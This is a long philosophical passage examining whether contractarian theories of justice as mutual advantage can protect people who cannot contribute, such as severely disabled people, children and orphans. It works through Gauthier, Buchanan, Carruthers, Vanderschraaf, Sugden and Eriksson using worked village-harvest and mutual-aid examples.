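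Gauthier expected the conflict to get worse. He thought technology had long enabled more and more people to raise the average level of well-being, but that new technology, especially in medicine, was making it possible to transfer more and more benefits to people who lower it. He was mainly concerned with disabled people who need services that cost more than they could ever produce, and he thought it a euphemism to speak of enabling them to live productive lives. He didn't have the old in mind, since they had paid for their benefits by working earlier.

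But a person who needs more than she produces may still produce something, like the farmer who added 1 sack to the harvest and needed 2. She is then a party to the bargain, though her share may not keep her alive. She is excluded only if her neighbours must choose between meeting all her needs and having nothing to do with her.

Children raise a different problem, because if only people who already contribute had rights, no young child would have any. Buchanan therefore takes Gauthier to include everyone who *can* contribute, and the natural way to include small children is to count what they will be able to do later. But a healthy baby will probably work one day, while a baby in the same village with a disease that will kill her at the age of four never will. On this view, only the healthy baby has standing, although both feel hunger and pain in the same way.

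### Four outcomes for someone with nothing to offer

In *The Disabled Contract*, Beaudry worries that the values behind social contract theories, such as reciprocity and rationality, exclude some people from contractual morality, especially people with severe intellectual disabilities. Such exclusion can mean several things, which critics do not always distinguish. Suppose a strong man wants to turn a disabled man out of his hut.

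| Outcome | What restrains the strong man | To whom he owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity without justice | He must not be cruel, though the disabled man has no right to the hut | The disabled man |
| Protection for someone else's sake | He has promised the man's sister to leave him alone | The sister |
| A reduced share | The man does a little useful work and can bargain for a little in return, perhaps a corner of the hut | The disabled man |
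| No protection | Nothing | Nobody |

A person is disposable, as the term is used here, if others may do whatever they like to him without breaking a duty to him or anyone else. On Hume's account, the weak creatures are not disposable, because others still have a duty to treat them gently. The farmer who adds a single sack may starve, but she isn't disposable either.

Gauthier's theory can make a severely disabled girl's protection depend on other people. If she has devoted parents whose cooperation the village needs, the villagers have reason to agree not to hurt her, but they owe this to her parents. If both parents die and nobody else with any bargaining power cares about her, the villagers may still be too kind to hurt her, but on this theory they would break no duty by doing so, even though nothing about her has changed.

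Buchanan makes the point more brutally in a 1990 article, which Farrelly also excerpts. He argues that if all moral rights depend on being able to contribute, we would violate no rights by using non-contributors in pain experiments, testing bullets on them or bronzing them to make statues. This shows only that non-contributors would have no rights of their own, since we might still wrong their parents. But some non-contributors have no parents or friends to speak for them, and anyone who accepts premise 1 and recognizes no other source of duties must regard these people as disposable.

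### Reciprocity and subject-centered justice

Buchanan's article calls the abilities to benefit and to harm other people strategic capacities, because people can use them to influence others who are purely self-interested. According to what he calls justice as reciprocity, only people with such capacities have rights. Subject-centered justice instead bases people's rights on other facts about them, such as their needs. For example, a starving child's hunger can support a claim on a subject-centered view, but under justice as reciprocity it doesn't count unless feeding her would bring some return.

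Buchanan thinks we should distinguish justice as reciprocity from the more modest and plausible idea that contributing to a project can give people special rights. If six people build a fishing boat, it seems fair that only they should have a share in it. But it doesn't follow that people can have rights only by contributing. If the crew pass a drowning man, he has a claim on their help even though he did no work on the boat.

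Appealing to fairness instead of self-interest also isn't enough to protect the weak. Buchanan describes a second version of justice as reciprocity that makes this appeal, but it still leaves out people who have nothing to give, as does the position Barry criticised in his reply to Gibbard.

A subject-centered theory can also leave the weak unprotected. In *The Morality of Inclusion*, Buchanan points out that utilitarianism is subject-centered, since it counts everyone's welfare, yet a utilitarian might refuse rights to some severely disabled people if recognising those rights would lower total welfare. Rejecting premise 1 therefore allows for duties to the weak, but some further principle has to establish them.

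Brian Barry's criticism of justice as mutual advantage applies to the forced harvester as well as to people who can't work. According to Lister, Barry objected mainly that when power is very unequal, the strong can dominate the weak instead of cooperating with them, so a theory that requires only mutual benefit permits rules that seem deeply unjust. Becoming more productive would not help the harvester. Barry's alternative, justice as impartiality, requires us to choose principles from a point of view where bargaining advantages have no influence. This does assume a moral commitment that a selfish person lacks, as Gauthier would object, but Barry was not trying to persuade selfish people to be just.

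### How institutions decide who can contribute

Premise 3 concerns what some people can do, and Buchanan argues that whether someone can contribute depends partly on which institutions other people choose. A person with dyslexia and a mild intellectual disability may be unable to manage in a society that runs on written contracts and instructions, but have no great difficulty among hunter-gatherers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013) describes a similar idea, the human variation model, according to which many of the difficulties disabled people face come from a mismatch between their characteristics and their surroundings.

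Imagine ten villagers who farm by a simple method that all of them can manage. Together they grow 100 sacks, or 10 each. Eight of them could switch to a more complicated method that produces 120 sacks, but the other two can't follow it. If the eight switch and keep the whole harvest, they get 15 sacks each and can truthfully say that the other two contribute nothing.

On the bargain view, the eight have no reason to consult the other two about the change, because they can do better without them. Buchanan concludes that justice as reciprocity is at best incomplete. It covers what contributors owe one another, but not whether a scheme of cooperation unjustly prevents others from contributing. A contractarian might answer that there is no such injustice, since nobody has any claims before cooperation begins. But this is a substantial claim, and it is harder to accept about two people who farmed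 alongside everyone else last year.

Under the justification test, the two can object that they will lose everything so that the others can have 5 more sacks each. The village might not have to give up the better method, because if it shared the 120 sacks equally, each of the ten would get 12 and nobody would be worse off than before.

A baby with a fatal disease could not contribute under any arrangement, so premise 3 is still true of some people. But it is true of many others only because of decisions that someone could have made differently.

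### Making people weak

The strong can also take away people's leverage on purpose, as the strong man could by confiscating his neighbour's scythe. Whether they gain from this depends on the resources it takes. In the earlier example of the two farmers, A gets 8 sacks a year by cooperating with B on fair terms. Suppose he could get 9 by driving her off her land and working it himself. As long as she can burn 2 sacks of his grain each year in revenge, he would end up with 7, so he does better to cooperate. But if he can stop her by hiring a guard for half a sack a year, he keeps 8.5 and does better to take her land. B then has no land, no labour to offer that he needs and no way to hurt him. On the bargain view, he now owes her nothing, not even compensation.

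Gauthier would say that A has violated the proviso. B was a possible partner when A attacked her, because they could both have had more by cooperating than either could grow alone. But A is choosing between 8 and 8.5 sacks, and what he could grow alone doesn't matter to him. Since Gauthier justifies the proviso only as a condition of cooperation, it gives B no further protection once she has nothing left to offer.

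In his 1990 article, Buchanan accepts that the proviso protects only potential contributors. Three years later, he treats it as a right that people have before they cooperate, and complains that Gauthier has added it *ad hoc* to make a harsh theory milder. Both readings cause trouble for Gauthier. If the proviso depends on the prospect of cooperation, A can escape it by making B useless. If it doesn't, the proviso protects B, but A's interests no longer explain why he should respect it.

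Strong people can keep others weak more easily by working together. Suppose a labourer adds 5 sacks to the harvest of any household that employs him. If five strong households compete to hire him, the one that hires him may have to pay him 4 sacks and keep 1. If they agree not to hire one another's labourers, and to send back any who run away, the wage might fall to 1 sack, leaving 4 for the employer. All five households gain from this agreement, and each has reason to keep it if the others do.

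On the bargain view, their agreement seems to create real duties. A household that hides a runaway labourer wrongs the other four, but the households do not wrong the labourer by sending him back. Gauthier would object that the labourers contribute too, and so belong in a wider agreement. But the five households have no reason to replace their own agreement with one that gives them less.

Carole Pateman and Charles Mills have argued that the history of the social contract looks much like this. Pateman (1988) held that the story of free and equal men agreeing to form a society leaves out a "sexual contract", which gave men power over women. Mills (1997) described a "racial contract" among white people, under which they treated one another as equals and everyone else as less than full persons whose land and labour they could take. He meant this partly as a description of what white people had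 actually done through conquest, slavery and law. Hume had similarly said that men could tyrannise over women as long as they stayed united.

The people these agreements excluded did useful work. Women raised children and ran farms, and slaves produced enormous wealth. But they often lacked the power to withhold their work, largely because other people had denied them property, weapons and the freedom to leave. The agreements therefore helped create the weakness that, on the bargain view, would excuse their exclusion.

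Pateman's and Mills's criticism should also worry defenders of the justification test. Many people who accepted slavery or the subjection of women said they believed in human equality but did not apply it to everyone. A slave-owner might sincerely apply the test among his friends and never think of applying it to his slaves. But the slaves can demand that he justify leaving them out, and he would have to defend his claim that they are not his equals. On the bargain view, he would only have to show that he and his friends would gain nothing by including them.

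## Protecting the weak through the interests of the strong

Powerful people usually care about some people weaker than themselves, such as their children and elderly parents, and they know that they may become helpless too. Some contractarians therefore reject the second premise of the vulnerability objection, that rules favouring B can be worthwhile for A only if B herself has the power to benefit or harm him.

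### People whom others love

G. R. Grice gave an early version of this reply in *The Grounds of Moral Judgement* (1967). As Eggers explains, Grice concedes that children under ten have too little bargaining power to get fundamental rights of their own. But many adults care about children and will insist on rules about how others treat them. Eggers calls this the indirect rights strategy because the rights belong to the adults. He cites a 1991 essay by Christopher Morris alongside Grice. Some contractarians say that such a child has protectorate status, meaning that she benefits from a duty that people owe to whoever demands it on her behalf.

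Suppose B has a small son, and A still gets 8 sacks by cooperating with her and 6 without her. If B would stop working with A rather than let him force the boy into his fields, then A loses 2 sacks by taking the boy. He will leave the boy alone if the boy's labour would bring in less than that. If it would bring in 3 sacks, A does better by taking the boy and losing B's cooperation. The boy's safety therefore depends on how useful B is to A as well as on how much she loves her son.

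The strategy works better when many people love children. The German contractarian Peter Stemmer doubts that this is enough, because he thinks a moral agreement can rest only on interests that everyone shares. Everyone may want a next generation to take over the work, but that supports only some protection for small children and no general ban on hurting or killing them. Eggers answers that people with different interests can still make a deal, as when two neighbours trade cherries for pears because each wants what the other has. A man who cares nothing for children might likewise accept a ban on hurting them in return for something he wants. If he refuses, there may be enough parents to agree on the ban among themselves and enforce it against him.

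Some of the weak can bargain for themselves. Eggers points out that children, disabled people and domesticated animals can offer affection and gratitude, which nobody can get from them by force. A father who wants his daughter's affection has a selfish reason to treat her well, though a neighbour who doesn't want it has no such reason.

*Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* (Cohen, 2016) argues that contractarianism is more inclusive than its critics and Gauthier himself sometimes suggest. Cohen thinks it can justify equal standing for human persons in some respects, and enough standing for many animals to require decent treatment, though some beings may have more standing than others. A result like this seems achievable if most people in a society care about children and animals.

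The interests of the strong are less likely to protect an orphan whom nobody loves. Most people have some feeling for children in general, and if the villagers do, they may protect her too. But if she comes from a family they despise and they feel only disgust when they see her, nobody will demand restraint on her behalf.

The villagers might also enjoy cruelty. In a village of ten households, for example, eight might like to watch orphans fight. Each of the eight would give up the fights for 1 sack but no less. The other two hate the fights, and each would pay up to 3 sacks to stop them. The two can offer at most 6 sacks together and the eight want 8, so no ban would benefit everybody. If the two were richer or more tender-hearted, they could buy the orphans' safety, but they would still have to pay for it.

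Gauthier's assumption that the parties take no interest in one another keeps cruelty out of the bargain, but it also keeps out affection. According to Eggers, Gauthier adopted it because people dispute whether anyone is truly altruistic, and he later allowed that a contractarian could include concern for others, since such concern is morally neutral. But if preferences about other people are morally neutral, the pleasure of watching orphans fight should count too. A contractarian who admits love and excludes cruelty has to explain the difference, and he can't do so by saying that cruelty is wrong, because he is still trying to derive what is wrong from the bargain.

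He might find a selfish reason instead. Almost everyone belongs to some minority whose religion or habits a majority dislikes, so almost everyone gains from limits on what majorities may impose. These limits would protect an unpopular sect whose members can bargain, but not the orphan, who can't. They might even stop the two kind households from imposing their feelings about her on the other eight.

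### People whom anyone might become

People who feel no affection for the weak may still protect them out of fear of becoming weak themselves. Suppose ten farmers each grow 10 sacks of grain a year, and one of them will lose the ability to work, but nobody knows which. If the other nine each give the tenth 1 sack, all ten will have 9. If they don't share, each farmer has a nine in ten chance of 10 sacks and a one in ten chance of starving. The average is the same, but most people would rather have 9 sacks for certain, so the farmers have a reason to share even if they don't like one another.

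This is a good argument for protecting people who become ill or disabled as adults. It doesn't work for a woman who has been disabled since birth, because her healthy neighbours know they weren't born with her condition and so have no reason to insure against it. Couples could insure their children before conceiving them, which would help her if her parents had done so. But they would only do it if they cared what happened to their children, which brings back the problem of affection, and people who know they will never have children have no reason to join.

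*Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of Peter Carruthers's 1992 book about the moral standing of animals, considers an argument from consistency. If we give standing to people who lose their mental powers in accidents, it would surely be intolerable to deny it to people born in the same condition. Most of us would agree, but the difference matters to a purely self-interested farmer, because he might still have such an accident.

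Carruthers rejects the insurance argument for two other reasons, both about dementia. The first is that many people don't want the same protections if they become senile, and say they hope somebody will kill them quickly. This doesn't seem decisive, because someone who wants a quick death still doesn't want to be tortured, and a rule could let people refuse treatment in advance while still protecting them from pain. The second is that an old man with dementia may not be the same person who made the agreement, since he has none of the same beliefs, desires or memories. If he isn't, self-interest gives the younger man no reason to protect him. But someone who expects to be confused and in pain at ninety usually dreads the pain as his own, and even if this is a metaphysical mistake, the dread would still motivate him to buy the insurance.

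Better information is a more serious threat. Suppose half the farmers learn from their family histories that they will stay healthy. They will leave the arrangement, since they would rather keep all 10 sacks than give one away. The other five can still insure one another, but only four of them will be able to work, so each will end up with 8 sacks instead of 9. If a doctor then identifies the one who will become disabled, the other four will leave too, leaving him uninsured. Rawls's veil of ignorance would stop the farmers from using this information, but a bargainer has no selfish reason to ignore it.

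### People who will contribute later

A contractarian can also give a baby moral standing because of the work she will do later. *Contractualism and Animals* adds that a child's suffering may affect the adult she becomes, so anyone who hurts the child may be violating the adult's rights.

This works well for injuries that last. If A breaks a girl's leg when she is three, she may still limp at thirty and hold it against him. It works less well for killing. If A kills her, she never becomes an adult whose rights he has violated. Carruthers says that contractualists could explain why killing babies is wrong if they accepted that it is wrong to prevent a rational agent from coming into existence, but he notes that this would affect their views on abortion and contraception. On the bargain view, someone who has badly injured a child might even have a reason to kill her, since she would then never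 grow up to take revenge.

Her protection also depends on who is deciding. Suppose the village uses 1 sack a year to feed her until she is twelve, after which she will add 2 sacks a year beyond what she eats. A man of twenty-five can expect to benefit, but a man of seventy probably can't unless he cares about those who will outlive him.

This still leaves out the baby whose disease will kill her at four. If the villagers don't know which babies are ill, they have some reason to protect all of them. But a doctor could take away a sick child's protection just by telling the villagers her diagnosis, when she is about to need more care.

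### A rule that covers every human

Carruthers thinks contractors, the people who agree on moral rules, should give standing to every human being. He is a contractualist who draws on Rawls and Scanlon, so he isn't defending the bargain view. But in *The Animals Issue*, a later essay with the same title as his book, he doesn't let contractors rely on moral beliefs they already hold, and he assumes they want rules that will keep the peace. A bargaining theorist could therefore use much of his reasoning.

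His main argument is that most people love their children and aged relatives as deeply as they love anything. If the law protected infants only as property, the state could take a baby for painful medical experiments and compensate the parents. Parents would resist with violence and band together with others, so contractors who want peace should agree that all humans have standing.

An example in the 1992 chapter shows why requiring people to respect one another's affections would not be enough. Someone's beloved Mercedes blocks the entrance to a mine, and a man trapped inside would have to wait five days for the owner to move it. The trapped man may destroy the car to get out, even if his life is not in danger. No parent could calmly accept the destruction of a child to spare someone the same wait. This is a good objection to Grice's strategy, because it suggests that protecting infants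 only for their parents' sake would give them less protection than their parents could accept.

Carruthers also has a slippery slope argument, which would cover orphans who may have no relatives to fight for them. No sharp line separates babies from adults, or people of low intelligence from people who cannot reason at all. If only rational agents had rights, unscrupulous people could keep moving the line until it excluded anyone they disliked. Someone might reply that we could prevent this by making rights proportional to rationality and explaining the theory clearly. Carruthers answers that most people are "not very deeply theoretical" and need a rule that is easy to understand. *Contractualism on animals*, a set of lecture notes for one of his courses, adds that someone who learned to ignore a baby's suffering might become a "moral monster" who could ignore anyone's.

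These arguments cover the orphan, the dying child and the woman disabled from birth, which the earlier replies could not do. But they rest on predictions that could be false. Many societies have allowed infanticide, or left old people to die, without collapsing. Carruthers replies that traditional beliefs kept these societies stable, and that we can no longer rely on such beliefs because people now expect to question them. He also points out that most of these communities were close to starvation and usually withdrew support rather than killed. He thinks they may still have recognised the standing of those they abandoned, just as a swimmer who gives up a rescue because the current is too strong does not deny that the drowning man matters.

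Modern evidence for Carruthers's predictions is mixed. Nazi Germany's murder of disabled people provoked protests from relatives and clergy, and some of the staff went on to run extermination camps, much as he would predict. But the protests ended only the official programme, and the killing went on less openly. Several democracies forcibly sterilised disabled people for decades without general unrest. People seem able to get used to the exclusion of a small group, especially if its members live in institutions where few others see them.

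### Why not animals as well

Animal rights activists have also used violence, and many people love their dogs. If contractors must include infants to keep the peace, it may seem that they should include animals too.

Carruthers doesn't think that people's concern for animals gives animals moral standing. Animal activists are acting on a moral belief about animals, and contractors may not rely on such beliefs. Love of pets is different, but he doubts that it is part of human nature, as love of children is. It may be a product of particular cultures, and contractors could decide to arrange society so that people don't form such attachments. He also thinks it is rarely as deep. If a child has a severe allergy to the family cat, most of us would think it wrong to keep the cat. Even if love of pets did give dogs and cats standing, it would leave out animals that people find hard to love.

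Carruthers thinks the slippery slope argument doesn't help animals either, because the boundary between humans and other species is obvious. He doubts that many people would take seriously someone who argued that excluding animals justifies murdering a human minority. The lecture notes make a similar point about sympathy, with the example that a butcher can kill animals for a living and still be a good father.

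Carruthers still has to explain why it is wrong to torture a cat. In his example, Astrid leaves the solar system alone in a rocket and, out of boredom, uses her cat as a dartboard. Nobody will ever know, so she can't upset any animal lovers. Carruthers says her act is wrong because it shows that she is cruel, and cruel people tend to be cruel to other people too. He accepts that this link depends on culture. Where people don't keep pets or use animals to teach children kindness, someone who slowly strangles a dog to improve the taste of its meat may not be showing cruelty.

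This is consistent, but it has an awkward consequence for humans. Carruthers lets contractors discourage love of pets because it may depend on culture. Love of a severely disabled newborn may also depend partly on culture, as some of the societies he discusses suggest. Contractors who found such love inconvenient could then discourage it rather than protect the child. Carruthers would presumably reply that love of one's own children is too deep in human nature to discourage, but the child's standing would then depend on an empirical claim about every kind of child. In *Contractarianism Gone Wild*, Boonin-Vail treats the claim that the theory excludes animals non-arbitrarily as one of Carruthers's central claims. Norcross denies that social contract theory can justify treating severely disabled humans better than animals with similar cognitive capacities, and says that the well-known versions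 beg the question against animals.

Shane Courtland offers a more Hobbesian argument about character, meant to protect both animals and weak humans. As Eggers reports it, strong people need partners, and nobody trusts a man who torments the weak, so the strong have reason to become people who don't torment them. Courtland cites evidence that violence towards animals and violence towards humans go together. Eggers answers that this evidence comes from people who grew up with ordinary morality, which already treats hurting the weak as a serious wrong. Among people who had never learned that morality, tormenting a cat might reveal nothing about a man's reliability. Even now, we might refuse to let such a man look after our children but still buy grain from him, and slave-owners had little trouble finding business partners.

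### Accepting that the theory excludes them

Contractarians could also stop trying to include everyone. Gauthier did this when he conceded that his theory does not support all our plain duties. Christopher Morris, in *Justice, Reasons, and Moral Standing* (1998), defends an account of justice based on mutual advantage and calls its implications "clearly revisionist". He quotes Gauthier's remark that contractarian morality may differ significantly from the morality we learn from "parents and peers, priests and teachers".

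There is a good deal to say for this. If we had grown up elsewhere, we would have learned different moral convictions and felt just as sure of them. People once felt sure that nobles deserved obedience and that heretics deserved to burn. A theory that had to agree with all our convictions could never show us which of them were mistaken. Contractarians can also repeat that they give a selfish man a reason to comply, while someone who just insists that the selfish man owes the weak more may have no such reason to offer. A contractarian also does not have to be callous, because Morris's theory is about the virtue of justice, and a person who owes the weak nothing as a matter of justice can still be kind to them.

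But the revision may be much larger than these remarks suggest. Morris discusses a problem that Gregory Kavka called group egoism. Everyone needs the cooperation of some other people, but not of everyone, so a powerful group may not need a weak one at all. The theory could then exclude a whole people, including healthy adults who have plenty to trade with one another. Carruthers sets a stricter limit on revision, saying that nobody will accept testing detergents on senile people and that a contract theory that could not rule this out would be doomed.

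The argument about upbringing also counts against the people who use it. Priests and teachers once taught that slaves had no claims on their masters, which served the masters' interests. If we should distrust convictions we hold only because someone taught them to us, we should distrust the convenient ones at least as much as the belief that a helpless baby matters.

It is also doubtful that a bargain among purely selfish people gives everyone a reason to comply. Eggers points out that people who care about others may not accept the rules that purely selfish people would. A man who loves his disabled sister has no obvious reason to accept a morality designed for people who love nobody. Eggers concludes that contractarians may have to choose between giving morality the simplest possible justification and finding rules that people will actually accept.

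### Duties about the weak and duties to them

Someone could accept that affection, insurance, future contribution or the need for peace would protect the weak and still object that the strong owe the weak nothing. If the villagers leave a disabled girl alone only because her parents insist on it, they have a duty concerning her, but they owe it to her parents. A man who hits her then has to apologise to her father, and her parents could let him hit her, much as they could let him use their cart.

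A duty that other people owe to a child's parents does not protect her from them, and a small child has more to fear from a violent father than from most strangers. Protectorate status is a little better, because a neighbour who cares about children in general could demand that parents not hurt them either. But she would still depend on having such a neighbour.

Carruthers has a better answer for his own theory. He denies that infants and people with dementia receive "second class moral citizenship". The contractors' reasons for giving them rights are indirect, but the rights are much the same as everyone else's. A city might let foreigners sue in its courts only because this attracts trade. A foreign widow who sues there still has a claim of her own, which the merchants who wanted the trade can't waive. Similarly, the villagers could give the girl a right that her parents can't waive and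 that a guardian can enforce in her name. So the objection is strong against Grice's strategy but much weaker against a general rule for all humans.

On the bargain view, a later generation of villagers would still do the girl no injustice by abolishing her right if they no longer needed the rule to keep the peace. The same is true of a healthy weaver whose trade dies out, because the view makes every right depend on somebody's advantage. By its standards, then, the girl's right is not second class. But the weaver may be able to learn another trade, while the girl can do nothing to make the villagers need her.

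If the villagers' interests never changed, her life might be just as good as it would be if they owed her protection for her own sake. But the explanation of why nobody may hit her would still be incomplete. Carruthers admits that common sense condemns cruelty to an animal because of what it does to the animal, and most people would say the same about the girl. If a man hits her, at least part of what makes it wrong is that it hurts her, whether or not it also threatens the peace of the village.

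In practice, the protection may be least reliable for the people who need it most. A girl born with a severe disability can't insure herself against it. If her parents abandon her and she is going to die young, nobody will protect her out of love or because she may be useful later. She can then rely only on the general rule protecting all humans, and the villagers have a selfish reason to include her in it only if excluding her would cause unrest, set a dangerous precedent or make them crueller to one another. If they have left such children to die for generations without any of these effects, they have no selfish reason to stop.

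## Conventions of aid that include people who cannot give aid

A villager who gains nothing by feeding such a girl may still have a selfish reason to feed her if his neighbours will punish him for refusing. Peter Vanderschraaf bases his answer to the vulnerability objection on this possibility. He thinks the rules of justice are conventions, roughly patterns of behaviour that each person does well to follow as long as the others do, although the group could have settled on a different pattern. A convention of feeding people who can't work could protect the girl even if nobody loved her or expected anything from her.

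In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, Vanderschraaf (2011) argues that the objection relies on what he calls a Contribution Requirement, under which people owe a share of the cooperative surplus only to those who can and do contribute to it. He thinks justice as mutual advantage does not need this requirement.

Vanderschraaf's later book, *Strategic Justice* (2019), lists the conditions that he thinks such a theory does need. As Eriksson (2022) explains them in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, people's interests must partly conflict, and contributors must do better under the rules than they would if nobody followed them. Each person must also expect the others to keep the rules in their dealings with her if she keeps them, and to stop if she breaks them. A healthy man who refuses to help with the harvest can therefore expect no grain. But these conditions don't settle what happens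 to a woman who is unable to help, because she neither keeps the rule nor breaks it. The Contribution Requirement would exclude her, but Vanderschraaf replaces it with the weaker rule that people must contribute if they can.

### Ten workers and a sickness collection

Sugden describes a simpler game, the Mutual Aid Game, that shows how selfish people could follow the weaker rule. He modelled it on some working-class communities in Britain before the welfare state, where workers took up a collection for anyone in the group who was too sick or injured to work.

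Suppose that in each period one of ten workers, chosen at random, falls sick, and each of the other nine decides whether to contribute to a collection for him. A contribution costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the sick worker, who needs the money more. If everyone contributes, then on average each worker pays 1 in nine periods out of ten and receives help worth 27 to him in the other. His average gain is therefore 2.7 − 0.9 = 1.8 a period, compared with 0 without a collection.

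A selfish worker would do better still if he took the money when he was sick and never gave any. Sugden's rule prevents this because the others contribute to a sick worker only if he is in good standing. Every worker starts in good standing, loses it if he fails to make a contribution that the rule requires, and regains it the next time he makes one.

To represent Vanderschraaf's idea, Sugden adds people who fall sick as often as the others but can never contribute. Suppose two of the ten are like this, and the rule treats them as always in good standing. Each of the eight contributors now receives only 21 when he is sick, because seven people contribute instead of nine. His average gain falls to 2.1 − 0.9 = 1.2, which is still better than 0. The two who can't contribute each gain 2.4 on average, since they receive 24 when they are sick and give nothing.

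Suppose one of these two is sick, and a contributor considers keeping his money. He would save 1, and the sick man could do nothing about it, but the contributor would lose his good standing with the other contributors. There is a one in ten chance that he will fall sick in the next period, before he can regain that standing, and miss out on 21. Refusing would therefore lose him about 2.1 on average if the scheme continues, so he does better to contribute as long as the chance of another period is more than about a half.

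The second premise of the vulnerability objection was that A does better under rules that favour B only if B can benefit or harm A. Here the contributors do better under a rule that favours two people who can neither benefit nor harm them, because the contributors enforce the rule on one another. So the premise is false as it stands.

But they would do better still under a rule that left the two out. Each contributor would then give aid only when another contributor was sick, which happens in seven periods out of ten, and his average gain would be 2.1 − 0.7 = 1.4.

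| Rule | Average gain of each contributor | Average gain of each worker who can't contribute |
|---|---|---|
| No collection | 0 | 0 |
| Eight contribute and help all ten | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Eight contribute and help only one another | 1.4 | 0 |

Each contributor gains 0.2 less under the inclusive rule because he also helps two people who will never help him. This loss grows with the number of people who can't contribute. If five of the ten couldn't contribute, each contributor would gain 0.3 by including them and 0.8 by leaving them out. If six couldn't, the other four would only break even under the inclusive rule, so they would have no selfish reason to prefer it to having no collection.

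### Providers and recipients

In Vanderschraaf's own game, the Provider-Recipient game, people can be useful at some times and helpless at others. As Eriksson describes it, the members of a community meet in pairs, with a new partner each round. Chance determines who is a provider, an active recipient or an inactive recipient. A provider produces a good and decides how much to offer his partner. An active recipient can accept or reject the offer, and if she rejects it, the whole good is destroyed. An inactive recipient can do nothing, so the provider can keep everything.

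It isn't obvious that anyone gains if providers give half to everyone. If half a good is worth exactly half as much as a whole one, sharing only moves value from one person to another, and someone who provides as often as he receives breaks even. The sickness collection works because a contribution is worth three times as much to the sick worker as to the giver. Vanderschraaf's game needs a similar difference in value, and the natural assumption is that a good is worth less to someone who already has plenty, as a hungry man's second loaf is worth less to him than his first.

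For example, suppose a whole good is worth 1 and half a good is worth about 0.71 (the square root of a half). Each person is a provider half the time, an active recipient a quarter of the time and an inactive recipient a quarter of the time. If providers keep everything and recipients put up with it, each person averages 0.50 a round. If providers share equally with active recipients only, the average is 0.60. If they share equally with everyone, it is 0.71. If half a good were worth only 0.5, the average would be 0.50 in all three cases.

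One of Vanderschraaf's results, as Eriksson reports it, fits payoffs of this kind. It concerns an unlucky person who meets only inactive recipients whenever he is a provider. Even he benefits from a rule of sharing with everyone if he is an inactive recipient more than 0.2929 (1 − √½) of the time. That is the break-even point for someone who is a provider whenever he is active, because he loses 0.2929 from the rule in each active round and gains 0.7071 in each inactive one.

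Vanderschraaf still has to stop providers from cheating inactive recipients, so he separates innocent people from guilty ones. A person is innocent if he has always offered half to other innocent people, and guilty if he has ever offered an innocent person less. Providers should offer half to anyone innocent and nothing to anyone guilty. Active recipients should accept any offer from an innocent provider and reject even a generous offer from a guilty one.

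In the example above, a provider who keeps a whole good instead of sharing it with an inactive recipient gains 0.29 that day. From then on, nobody offers him anything when he is a recipient, and active recipients reject whatever he offers. He gets something only when he is a provider and meets an inactive recipient, so his average falls from 0.71 to 0.25, and in a single further round he loses more, on average, than he gained.

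This threat works only if recipients carry it out. But a recipient who rejects a generous offer from a guilty provider goes hungry that day, and under the rules as Eriksson describes them, accepting the offer would not make her guilty. If providers expect hungry people to accept, they have less to fear from cheating. The community could fix this by treating anyone who accepts such an offer as guilty too.

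### Why contributors would keep the inclusive rule

However, Eriksson points out that with the right system of punishment, self-interested people can keep up nearly any kind of behaviour. The eight workers could enforce a ban on helping the other two by withdrawing good standing from anyone who gives those two money. So the fact that a rule is stable once everyone follows it doesn't explain why self-interested people would adopt it.

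Eriksson accepts that Vanderschraaf has explained why people who are sometimes helpless would share with each other. Her objection concerns people who are inactive all or nearly all of the time. A provider who keeps the whole good when he meets a permanently disabled woman gains 0.29, and he loses nothing later unless other people punish him. But they would all like to do the same, so they have a common interest in a rule that doesn't protect her.

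No single worker can gain by refusing to help the two, because the other seven would punish him. But if all eight change the rule together, each gains 0.2 a period. This is a serious problem for contractarians, since it suggests self-interested people would not agree to the inclusive rule.

Vanderschraaf can reply that, as Eriksson reports, he says only that rational, self-interested people *can* agree to share equally, not that they would choose the inclusive rule. People also usually grow up with their conventions rather than choosing them together, and a worker who stops helping the two before the others have agreed to the change will lose his good standing. This could keep a convention going for a long time, whether it is kind or cruel.

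The eight can only exclude people they can identify. A later article in Swedish, *Rättvisa som ömsesidig nytta* (Eriksson 2024), considers two selfish reasons for keeping the inclusive rule. It may be impossible to tell who will never contribute, or it may cost too much to find out. If checking cost each contributor 0.3 a period, he would get 1.1 by leaving the two out and 1.2 by helping them. Checking may cost more than it saves when only a few people can't contribute. But Eriksson answers that severe disabilities are often easy to see. Many policies also help disabled people specifically, and a government could save money by abolishing those policies with hardly any checking.

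In her earlier article, Eriksson suggests that the effort of working out who would repay aid might instead explain our moral feelings. If our ancestors did better by sharing with anyone in need than by keeping track of who would repay them, we may have inherited a tendency to share with everyone. This is plausible, but it gives a selfish man no reason to go on sharing once a doctor has told him who will never recover.

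Another way to include everyone is to count more things as contributions. Some philosophers have suggested that severely disabled people contribute by trusting others or by obeying the law. Restraint can be valuable, as one of Vanderschraaf's examples shows. Two musicians both need quiet to practise, so each contributes by putting his instrument away while the other plays. But a man who has no instrument would be quiet anyway, so nobody needs to offer him anything for his silence. Likewise, a man who can't move gives up nothing by not burgling houses, so his neighbours have no selfish reason to reward him for it. Even if they did, Eriksson notes, they might promise only not to burgle *his* house, which wouldn't provide the food he also needs.

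Eriksson also thinks Vanderschraaf violates his own standard. Vanderschraaf criticises Gauthier for having people bargain from a starting point that already includes property rights, because a theory of mutual advantage should not assume the morality it is meant to derive. But Vanderschraaf's own reason for dropping the Contribution Requirement seems to be that keeping it leads to results most of us find unjust, which is also a moral reason.

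Vanderschraaf could answer that he has added no moral premise and has only shown that mutual advantage is compatible with more conventions than people thought. But mutual advantage is also compatible with the convention under which the two disabled workers get nothing. If he says that this convention and the one that includes them are both just, he has no answer to the vulnerability objection for people who live under the convention that excludes them. If he says that only the inclusive convention is just, he needs some reason besides the contributors' advantage, because they do better under the convention that excludes the disabled workers.

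### Mutual advantage or humanity

Sugden agrees that the inclusive rule can be a stable convention, but he denies that it is mutually advantageous. Vanderschraaf can point out that everyone does better under the whole rule than with no rule, since the contributors gain 1.2 and the other two gain 2.4. Sugden looks instead at the relationship between those who can help and those who can't. He imagines mutual aid starting as an unspoken agreement between two self-interested people, such as neighbouring farmers who help each other with the harvest, and then spreading. No such agreement would start between someone who can help and someone who never can.

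Sugden's comparison seems better for deciding whether including the other two benefits the contributors. If the rule also required each contributor to throw a coin worth 0.1 into the river every period, he would still do better than with no rule, but throwing away the coin would not benefit him.

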